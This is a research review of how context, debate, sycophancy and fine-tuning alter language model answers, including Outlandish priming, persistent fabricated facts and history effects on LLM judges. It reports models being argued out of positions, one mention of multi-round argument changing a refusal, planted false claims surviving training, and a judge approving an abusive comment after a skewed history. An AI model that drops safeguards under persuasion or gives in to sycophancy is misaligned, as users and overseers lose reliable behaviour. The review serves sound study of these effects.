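GPT-5 was much easier to persuade than Claude Sonnet 4. Across five techniques, including appeals to values, social norms and empathy, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 61% to 73% of cases, and Claude did so in 15% to 29%. But Claude's choice of tools changed nearly as often as GPT-5's, which was also true after debate.

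When a persuader used information or empathy, the models' stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their choice of tools kept changing as the conversation continued. To test the effect of reading, Geng and colleagues compared texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer excerpts from two conservative books generally led to more changes, while any change from two progressive books tended to appear early.

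### How this differs from agreeing with the user

Models often adjust their answers to match what the user seems to think, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy can't easily explain the changes after reading, because no user had expressed an opinion. It may contribute to the changes during debate and persuasion, where the opposing arguments come from a conversation partner who clearly wants agreement.

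Nam and colleagues compared the two influences on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking tools. They first found each model's usual answer, yes or no. They then placed the opposite answer in the context, either as the user's strong belief or as the model's own reply in two earlier turns. The percentages are the share of answers that went against the model's usual one:

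| Model | No added opinion | Opinion in earlier replies | Opinion of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 39.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8% | 22.9% | 9.0% |

Claude and Gemini agreed with the replies attributed to them more often than they agreed with the user. Sycophancy toward the user would not explain this difference, but a tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies could. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the opinion appeared twice as the model's reply and only once as the user's belief. Still, a model trained only to disagree with mistaken users could be swayed by its own earlier replies.

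### When changing an answer is justified

A model that never changed its answer after reading something would be useless for research. Probability theory gives a standard for how much a text should matter. If A and B are two competing answers and *t* is the text, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid t)}{P(B \mid t)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(t \mid A)}{P(t \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the text would be if A were true with how likely it would be if B were true. Suppose a model starts with an 80% probability for A, or odds of 4 to 1, and then reads a report that is twice as likely if B is true. The odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the model should still answer A. Two more reports of the same strength from independent sources would lower the odds to 1 to 2, and the model should switch to B. If the extra reports are copies of the first, they provide no new evidence and the odds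 should stay at 2 to 1.

By this standard, one wrong answer from a knowledgeable user can be a good reason for some doubt. Five repetitions of the model's own wrong answer are not five times as much evidence as one, because each later reply could have copied the one before. The further drop in accuracy from one planted mistake to five is therefore hard to justify.

A model should similarly discount a persuader's arguments. A persuader told to defend one side will argue for it whether or not it is right, so the fact that it argues is no evidence for that side, though any new facts it mentions may be. The same applies to a long book that defends one political position. A model that knows equally long books defend the other side shouldn't change its view much just because this one was in the context.

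Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer, so the percentages from Geng and colleagues don't show how many of the changes were mistakes. Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same arguments for both sides in different orders. If its final position depended on which side came last, at least some of the change would come from the order of the arguments rather than their strength.

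Whether earlier text should influence an answer also depends on the answer's purpose. Someone who asks a model to read a book and explain how it changes the case for gun control wants the book to influence the answer, but a company that relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't want ten rounds of argument from another model to change that refusal.

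## What fine-tuning on new text does to unrelated answers

Fine-tuning a model on new text can change its answers to unrelated questions. This change lasts beyond the session, unlike the effect of a debate or a book in the context.

### Priming by further training

In 2018 van Schijndel and Linzen trained finished language models a little more on a few sentences that shared a grammatical structure. New sentences with this structure then had lower surprisal. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) used this method in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* to find out which structures a model treats as similar. They compared five kinds of relative clause, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee", and two kinds of sentence that joined verbs with "and".

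Their 75 models were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. They trained each model on 20 sentences with a structure *X* and measured how far surprisal fell on 50 sentences with a structure *Y*:

$$A(Y \mid X) = \text{surprisal}_{\text{before}}(Y) - \text{surprisal}_{\text{after } X}(Y)$$

The two sets of sentences shared only function words and some modifiers. Surprisal tended to fall more for structures where it started high, so the researchers subtracted the part of each fall that the starting surprisal predicted. After this correction, training on any of the seven structures lowered surprisal more for sentences with that structure than for sentences with a different one. Training on one kind of relative clause also lowered surprisal more for the other kinds than for sentences with "and" that used the same words. Prasad and colleagues concluded that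 the models track abstract properties of sentences.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the test with models that could not have learned grammar from it. Some only counted sequences of up to four words. The others were the original LSTMs, this time trained on the 20 sentences with their words in random order. With both kinds of model, surprisal still fell more for sentences with the same structure than for sentences with different ones, for six of the seven structures. These effects were smaller than the original ones, so grammar may have contributed to the original ones. But surprisal can also fall after training because word sequences are familiar or words have similar meanings, and the original test had no minimum effect size to rule this out.

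### The Outlandish dataset

These experiments asked whether a model picks up a pattern that it should pick up. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, a study from Google DeepMind, measured how far a single new text affects answers that it should leave alone. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write most of the 1,320 short texts in a dataset called Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords:

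| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colors | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories. The categories range from true facts through boring stories, fantastical stories and false encyclopedia entries to words in random order. The experiment ran separately for each text:

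1. Record the keyword's probability at its place in the text. Also record its probability after a set of unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is".
2. Train the model on ordinary data in batches of eight examples, with one adjustment of the weights after each batch. In 20 to 40 consecutive batches, replace one of the eight examples with the text.
3. Record the same probabilities again.

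Two scores compare the probabilities after training with those before:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)} \qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid t_j)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid t_j)}$$

Here *k* is the keyword, *c* is the part of the text before it, and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the unrelated openings. The memorization score, $S_{\text{mem}}$, measures how well the model learned the text. The priming score, $S_{\text{prime}}$, measures how far the keyword spread to unrelated answers. A score of 1 means no change.

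Suppose the keyword's probability in its own text rises from 0.00001 to 0.8, which gives a memorization score of 80,000. With three openings, the priming score might work out as follows. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Opening | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of sand is | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| The color of polluted water is | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 200 |
| The color of a brick is | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |

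The priming score is the average of the three ratios, about 101. The keyword's average probability rose by much less, from 0.00037 to 0.0053, or about 14 times, because averaging ratios gives the most weight to openings where the keyword was least likely at first. A system that samples its answers would still produce the keyword only about once in 190 answers to these openings.

### How far a new word spreads

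One of the texts claims that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, PaLM-2, a Google language model, also used "vermilion" for the colors of sand, polluted water and human skin. One answer described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In some cases "vermilion" replaced an answer that the model had previously been very likely to give, such as "gray" for sand.

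Fine-tuning on a new text had much less effect on answers to prompts about other themes. A text about a color mainly changed answers about colors, although Sun and colleagues still found a small effect on answers about countries or jobs.

The researchers then tried to predict the spread before training by comparing eight measurements, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text before training. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The same relationship appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. A developer could therefore check a new text for risky words with a single run of the model.

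The priming score divides by the keyword's starting probability, so rare words might seem to spread further just because they start lower. This can't explain the whole relationship, because the relationship also appeared among the 110 texts for a single keyword, which share the same openings and therefore the same starting probabilities.

Three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern, even with only one every 20 batches. When Sun and colleagues inserted two texts on different themes during the same training, each caused about as much priming as it did alone. When they placed the texts in the context instead of training on them, the keyword's starting probability predicted priming much less well, so the rule for fine-tuning doesn't transfer well to carry-over within a session.

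Learning surprising words may affect unrelated answers more because the model has to change more to learn them. Raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.5 means increasing its log-odds by 11.5, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 means increasing them by only 2.2. If so, priming should increase along with memorization. Over the first five weight updates, the two increased together in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues consider the mechanism unknown.

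### Rewriting the text before training

Sun and colleagues developed two ways to reduce priming. The first, which they call the stepping-stone method, changes the text:

1. Find texts in which the model gives the keyword a very low probability.
2. Have a language model rewrite each one with the same facts, but with some explanation and a closely related word before the keyword.
3. Train on the new version.

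For example, one text claims that the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first says that the banana is bright red-orange instead of its usual yellow, which makes "vermilion" much less surprising when it appears.

The researchers applied this method to 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still learned the original claims. In PaLM-2, rewording the text and shuffling its sentences reduced priming less than this method did, and so did spelling out the claim's consequences.

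This is also the best evidence that a low starting probability causes priming, because the rewriting changed the probability while keeping the claim. However, the score measures only the keyword, so it would not show whether training on the new version made "red-orange" spread instead. Sun and colleagues suggest that later versions could include synonyms and related terms.

### Discarding the largest weight changes

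The second method leaves the text alone and edits the result of training:

1. Save a copy of the weights before training on the text.
2. Train as usual for 20 batches.
3. Subtract the old value of each weight from the new one to get its change.
4. In each group of weights, cancel the largest 8% of the changes and keep the rest.

Researchers often keep only the largest changes, because these usually preserve most of what a model has learned. When Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15%, both the memorized text and the priming survived. When they kept only the next 15%, priming fell, so they tried the reverse of the usual practice and removed only the largest changes.

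| Model | Fall in priming after rewriting | Fall in priming after discarding the top 8% |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM-2 predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding only the top 4% had a mild effect. The percentage reductions in priming apply to a ratio, so even a large reduction can leave some. If a text had made a word 100 times as likely, a 96% reduction would leave it four times as likely.

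Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and can't explain why it lets a model learn a text without spreading the text's keyword into unrelated answers. Rewriting has a clearer rationale, but someone must identify the surprising word in each text, which is easier in a dataset built around single keywords than in ordinary training data.

### How long inserted facts last

An earlier study by some of the same researchers tested whether further training on other text erases a stray fact. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted false claims while fine-tuning PaLM-8B on an instruction dataset, then stopped inserting them and continued the fine-tuning.

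The researchers first used short false statements from an existing dataset. After 100 insertions, the model retained them for thousands of steps. They then wrote five longer claims that conflict with common knowledge, including one that mammals came from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each claim had at least 200 wordings with the same keywords, so the model could not learn it by memorizing one string.

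After training on 200 of these wordings, the model could still predict keywords from the claim 10,000 steps later. Forgetting was fast at first and then leveled off. Even after only ten presentations, the model could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. Showing the claim once every 1,200 batches was enough for the model to keep predicting the keywords correctly.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues wrote mundane versions that used the same keywords in sensible statements, and versions with the words in random order. The model forgot both much faster, and both caused less priming. After learning the claim about Uranus, the model used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travel and their DNA content.

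The mundane versions are easier to explain because their keywords already fit the surrounding text, so the model needs only small changes to predict them. Surprise alone can't explain the jumbled versions, because words in random order are also hard to predict. Perhaps a coherent false claim links "79" to mammals, while a jumble of words creates no clear link that a later question about mammals could trigger. The researchers compare the pattern to human memory, which tends to favor moderately novel experiences, but this resemblance doesn't explain how the pattern arises in the model. It is also uncertain how general the pattern is, because there were only five claims.

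The evidence is better on why the false claims survived later training. The researchers compared the overall direction of the weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The changes from two successive rounds of training on the same claim had a similarity of 0.88. The changes from training on a claim and those from ordinary fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.003, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to reverse what the claim had changed.

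The 2024 study also erased the claims, using a method that looks like the opposite of the later remedy. Every 500 steps, the researchers kept the largest 15% of the weight changes and canceled the rest. The model then almost never predicted the keywords correctly, but its performance on the fine-tuning task barely suffered. This worked whether the claim appeared once every 800 steps or about once every 25.

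The two results may differ because of how often the inserted text appeared. In the 2024 test, nearly all the batches held only ordinary data. That data probably caused most of the largest changes, so canceling the smaller ones removed the claim. In the 2025 experiment, every batch included the inserted text. The studies also measured memory differently. The 2024 study counted how often the keyword was the model's top prediction. The 2025 score was a ratio of probabilities, which can stay very high after a word stops being the top prediction, so it could detect a memory that the earlier measure would have missed.

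### Losing facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning can make a model use a new word in the wrong place. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that it can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result and looked for its cause.

They asked the model simple questions such as "What is the capital of France?" 20 times each, with different examples in the prompt. They classified a fact as known if the model consistently answered correctly and as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts left out of the training. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two larger models showed the same trends.

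In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the task, and its accuracy on the left-out facts reached 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on the left-out facts fell by about 15 points. When the researchers trained only on known facts as a control, that accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss.

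Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent it. The simpler one trains only the attention weights and freezes everything else, including the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's neurons. The other, self-distillation, trains all the weights but penalizes changes in the model's output:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy of it, called the teacher.
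3. Continue training on known and new facts, and add a penalty whenever the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $q_i$ is the teacher's probability for token *i*, $p_i$ is the model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version also averages over positions in the text and applies a temperature to both sets of probabilities.) If the teacher gives two answers 90% and 10% and the model shifts to 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.23. It is zero when the two agree.

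| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on left-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | about 91% |
| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to change a model's style or format. Self-distillation is more useful when the model has to learn the new facts, since it cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points. Penalties on how far the weights moved worked much less well, leaving accuracy between 78% and 84%.

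Self-distillation and attention-only training also helped with more realistic data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, compared with 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A model judging answer quality chose the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training and 47.2% for attention-only training.

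The original model's accuracy was 82.0% before any fine-tuning and 79.5% after ordinary training, so only about 2.6 of the 7.4 points (calculated before rounding) were a loss from its starting accuracy. The model had gained the rest early in training and later lost them.

Developers can also keep facts that are new to the model out of the training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) treats several existing remedies as ways of matching the data to what a model has already learned. This doesn't help a developer who wants to add new knowledge.

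### Why new facts interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach a model to answer questions whether or not it knows the answers, the new facts might use up its limited capacity, or they might disturb old facts that have similar internal representations.

To compare these explanations, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds of facts perfectly. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the cause were a habit of guessing or a lack of capacity, the two drops should have been similar, because the number of new facts and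 the training were the same.

The researchers then replaced one or two tokens of the invented names with random ones. They measured how similar the original model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, and taught it 10,000 facts of each kind:

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
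| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each name to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Bergadena, and for every other name in proportion to its overlap with Bergadena. Milan overlaps with it, so "Greece" also becomes more likely for Milan. New facts with different answers partly cancel each other out, so in this theory the typical disturbance grows with

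$$\sqrt{M \times \overline{\rho^2}}$$

where *M* is the number of new facts and $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared overlap with the old name. The model loses an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the gap between the logits of the right answer and its nearest rival. Facts with a large gap are therefore safer.

The theory ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but the measured similarities can't be used as its overlap values. If they were, *M* times the squared overlap would be about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names, so the theory would predict more damage from the identifiers, when in fact they did less. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as a guide to the order of the effects, not their size.

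*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives a different mathematical account. In this account, each new fact also disturbs the old ones, but the important part is the error that all the new facts share. If their answers lie in the same region of the possible answers, every new fact moves probability in the same direction, and the effects add up instead of canceling. Overlap between particular pairs of names then hardly matters, though overlap between the new names and the average old name still does. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by varying how concentrated the new answers are while keeping the names the same.

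Fine-tuning on new facts may also change how a model processes the question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that training on new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, while training on known facts strengthened it. Errors rose markedly when all the training data of one type was new, even if the amount of new knowledge was small. This would fit Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that some of the lost facts are still in the weights but the model has become worse at recalling them.

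### A trace of when the model learned something

A model also retains information about the order of its fine-tuning data. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with questions and answers about a different group of famous people. They replaced the names with made-up ones, such as random strings or "prickly cyan mouse", so that the model could not match them to people in its earlier training data.

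After the last training stage, the researchers asked the model about the names in a form it had not seen in training and recorded its activations. They then averaged the activations for the names from each stage. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four separate training runs gave roughly parallel lines.

The researchers then trained probes to tell which of two stages a name came from. On names they had not seen, the probes were over 90% accurate at telling the first stage from the last, but less accurate for neighboring stages, especially early ones. On a model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, probes scored 50%, the same as guessing. The result also held in small Qwen models, and probes reached about 85% on Llama-3.1-8B after a more limited form of fine-tuning.

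Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested what the line represents by training the model again on one of the earlier groups. That group's average moved to the most recent end, so the line doesn't record when the model first saw a name. It doesn't simply record the last time either, since training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved that group further towards the recent end. The researchers also trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent. The averages kept their original order, and probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy for random strings and 60% for the more natural names.

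To test whether the line only reflects how confident the model is about each name, the researchers matched early and late names on several measures of confidence and on the size and spread of the model's internal numbers. At most positions in the text, the probes did about as well on the matched names as on an equally small random sample.

The trace is tied mainly to names rather than to individual statements. In another test, every name appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training.

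A trace of recency in a model doesn't show that the model favors recent facts when it answers. Each name appeared with only one set of facts, so the model never had to choose between an older answer and a newer one. After extra training on the task, a model could correctly say which of two stages a new name came from 79.8% of the time, so it can use this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models ordinarily use it. To test directly whether a model favors recent facts, researchers could teach it one birthplace for a person in an early stage and another in a late stage, then ask for the birthplace.

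The experiment with invented places gives a reason to doubt that models generally favor recent facts. The random identifiers were as recent as the realistic names, but they displaced far fewer of the facts the model had already learned.

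## Effects on evaluation and on models used as judges

People who use a model to grade exam answers or moderate comments often put many items in one prompt so that the model processes the instructions only once. Others send the items one at a time in a single conversation. Either way, when the model judges the twelfth item, its context holds at least eleven other items and eleven verdicts, and nothing in a transformer prevents these from influencing the next verdict.

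### The same item among different neighbors

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much a model's verdict on an item depends on the other items in its batch. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items in each of three tasks: spotting harmful comments, grading short student answers and rating reviews. The researchers randomly split the items into batches of 25, reshuffled them into new batches, and counted the decisions that changed. For comments and student answers, 11% to 22% of decisions changed, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than when the researchers only reworded the instructions or renamed the item labels.

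In one example, Qwen3-4B graded a correct student answer as correct when it was the only answer in the prompt. It graded the same answer as only partly correct in two random batches and as correct in a third. It gave each of these grades a probability of at least 85%, so high confidence in a grade did not rule out an effect from the batch.

Batching hardly changed the overall quality of the judging, as measured by AUROC. For comments, AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random harmful comment above a random harmless one. It changed by −0.033 to +0.010, because some items moved up and others moved down. Xie and Alanwar also cite a study in which batches of 25 to 100 items lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and cut token costs by more than 80%. Batching may therefore be good enough for estimating how many comments on a site are harmful, but not for deciding whether to delete a particular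 one.

A small influence on scores can change many decisions. Suppose that each item has a hidden score, that the judge approves items above a threshold, and that half of all items pass. If the context accounts for a share *D* of the variation in scores, two random batches give an item different decisions with a probability of

$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. A share of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% changes 14.4%. Because of the square root, cutting the influence of the context to a tenth still leaves almost a third of the changes.

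To find out which parts of the earlier text influenced later decisions, the researchers edited the text while the model was partway through a batch. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of later decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. The effect was smaller in four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, where new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions. It was smallest on the easy task of rating reviews, at 2.9% to 3.9%.

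Checking several criteria for one item in a single call can cause similar problems. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), checking criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more likely to mark a criterion as met. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites studies in which models judged more reliably when they saw several items together. Seeing other items probably helps most when ranking them and least when checking each against a fixed standard.

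### Good neighbors can lower a score

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the quality of earlier items raises or lowers later scores. Models rated how well passages answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch began with passages that human assessors had rated 3 in one condition and 0 in the other. The remaining passages were the same in both conditions, and all had a human rating of 2.

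The researchers ran 20 trials for each of ten queries. Averaged over the queries, the models gave the later passages these scores:

| Model | After 4 relevant passages | After 4 irrelevant passages | After 8 relevant passages | After 8 irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
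| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

All four models scored later passages lower when the first four passages were relevant than when they were irrelevant. This effect, called threshold priming, also occurs in human assessors. The earlier items seem to set the standard for the later ones. On a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave later passages an average score of 1.84 after eight irrelevant passages and 0.61 after eight relevant ones.

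The effect didn't always go in the same direction. The largest Llama model showed a slight reversal in the longest batches, and on a query about Medicare, GPT-4 gave higher scores after relevant passages in the two shorter kinds of batch. The experiment also had no condition in which the model rated a passage alone, so it can't show whether relevant passages lower the scores of those around them or less relevant passages raise them.

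*Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tried to reduce the gap by telling the model to imitate a certain personality. A personality high in openness narrowed the gap in all eight set-ups for Llama-3-70B but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. The researchers didn't check whether the scores became more accurate. A narrower gap doesn't show that they did, because a personality that led the model to give every passage the same score would also close the gap.

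### Temkit's test of earlier verdicts

Temkit's single-author preprint examines whether earlier verdicts shift later ones. The May 2026 version covered 75,898 responses from 11 models. A June revision added a twelfth model, bringing the total to 84,088 responses. Several of the revision's tables still cover the original 11 models, as do the figures below unless stated otherwise.

The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each subject had seven clearly good test items, seven borderline ones and seven clearly bad ones. Each model judged every item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were all correct, and were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each model judged every item ten times in each condition.

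The bias score is the probability of a target answer after a history minus its probability in a fresh context. The target is "yes" after a history of mostly "yes", and "no" after the two other kinds. A positive score after a one-sided history therefore means that the model moved towards the history's majority verdict. The average scores were:

| History | Bias score | Meaning under this definition |
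|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.107 | "No" became 10.7 points less likely |
| Half "yes", half "no" | −0.097 | "No" became 9.7 points less likely |
| 90% "yes" | +0.049 | "Yes" became 4.9 points more likely |

All three kinds of history moved the judges towards "yes". But the abstract and several figures wrongly describe the first result as a pull towards "no", because they treat negative scores as conforming to the history. Temkit's statement that balanced histories push judges towards "no", which the section on measurement repeated, has the same error.

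In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten. After ten turns of mostly "no", it approved the comment all ten times. In a separate test on code, the model's average probability of starting its answer with the token "yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context. That probability rose after a history of mostly "yes" and also after a history of mostly "no".

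The headline figure of −0.054 is an average of scores with opposite targets. If every history raised "yes" by 9 points, the three scores would be −0.09, −0.09 and +0.09, with an average of −0.03, even though the slant of the history had no effect. The headline figure therefore doesn't show that models follow their earlier verdicts.

### Why a run of rejections might help the next item

Judges answered "yes" about 6 percentage points more often after mostly "no" answers than after mostly "yes" answers. The gap was wider for borderline items. According to Temkit's regression, "yes" became about 21 percentage points more likely after mostly "no" answers, 16 points after a balanced history and 4 points after mostly "yes" answers. Judgments of clearly bad items hardly changed.

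Threshold priming would produce this pattern, since a borderline item looks better after a series of bad ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier items' quality from the effect of their verdicts, because the two always matched. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied them independently. It found that the facts of past cases had a contrast effect like threshold priming, while the recorded outcomes pushed new decisions in the opposite direction. In a run of justified rejections, the two effects may partly cancel out.

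The judges may also have learned the intended standard from the histories. After one-sided histories, verdicts moved on average towards the answer that Temkit had marked as correct. GPT-4.1 Nano was very strict on code in a fresh context, at 13% for "yes", even though a third of the items were clearly good and another third were borderline. Judging an item in a fresh context removes the influence of other items but doesn't ensure a correct verdict.

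Missing data could also explain part of the shift. The software couldn't read 10.8% of the answers from fresh contexts, compared with 7.0% to 8.2% of the answers given after a history.

### Uncertainty, negative histories and length

Temkit reports that the effect is about twice as large on items where the model is uncertain. The average score was −0.127 for items on which the model's fresh answers varied most and −0.041 for items on which they never varied. The correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the change is weaker evidence, because chance alone produces larger changes when the model is uncertain. If a model approves an item half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when the history has no effect. The average scores are better evidence because chance differences in opposite directions average out.

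Histories of mostly "no" changed verdicts on the same item by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.2 points for histories of mostly "yes". The ratio between them was 1.62, which fell to 1.52 in the revised data. These figures measure the size of the change and ignore its direction. On average, histories of mostly "no" moved verdicts away from "no".

Longer histories did not have a larger effect. The score was almost unrelated to history length when the earlier verdicts were mostly "no" or mostly "yes", and there was only a tiny trend when they were balanced. The shortest history had five turns, so a single earlier verdict might already produce most of the effect.

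Temkit also placed five turns skewed towards "no" at the start or end of a balanced 50-turn history, or spread them through it, and found almost the same score each time. This doesn't show that five such turns are enough to shift verdicts, because balanced histories shift verdicts on their own and the comparison didn't include a history of 50 balanced turns.

In a further test, three models each judged all 21 items of a subject in one conversation, with the model's earlier verdicts left in the history. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit interprets this as drift, but the items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, so a perfect judge would have shown nearly the same rise.

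### Using earlier answers to detect bias

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, use a model's earlier answers to find biases that appear in fresh contexts. For an answer *a*, they calculate

$$B(a) = P_{\text{single}}(a) - P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

To get the first share, they ask a question 30 times, each in a fresh context, and count how often the model answers *a*. For the second, they ask it 30 times in one conversation, where the model can see its previous answers.

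Asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in fresh contexts but only about 10% of the time in the conversation. The B-score of 7 is the difference, about 0.6. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the ten digits' scores add up to zero and the other nine total about −0.6. A positive score marks an answer that the model gives more often in fresh contexts. A score near zero can mean that the model has no bias towards the answer, has a firm preference for it, or gives it because it is correct.

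Across eight models, the most common fresh answer scored an average of 0.41 for random choices, 0.27 for opinions, and 0.15 for hard questions where that answer was wrong.

Vo and colleagues also used the score to decide which answers to trust, rejecting any that scored above a threshold. On three standard benchmarks, adding this check to the model's stated confidence improved the decisions by 5.2 to 18.3 percentage points for four models. Adding it to a measure of how often the model gave the same answer in fresh contexts improved them by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking the question many times, which doesn't require the long conversation.

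The B-score shows that two conditions differ but not which of them is biased. Seeing its earlier answers helps a model spread its choices evenly when it has to pick digits at random, but if a question has one best answer, the model makes a mistake when it varies its answer because it has already given that one. Temkit suggests the B-score as a way to monitor judges that work through many items in one conversation, but the score comes from repeating a single question, so it doesn't measure how ten different items affect the judgment of the eleventh. It also takes a lot of computation, with 60 answers per question. In the conversation, the model processes the first copy of the question 30 times, the second 29 times and so on, for a total of 465.

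### Tests of the models themselves

Carry-over between items affects benchmarks in the same way. If a researcher runs all the questions of an exam through one session, the score for each question can depend on the questions before it. The choice and order of worked examples also affect scores, as with GPT-3's bias toward recent labels. Two teams could therefore report different scores for the same model on the same questions.

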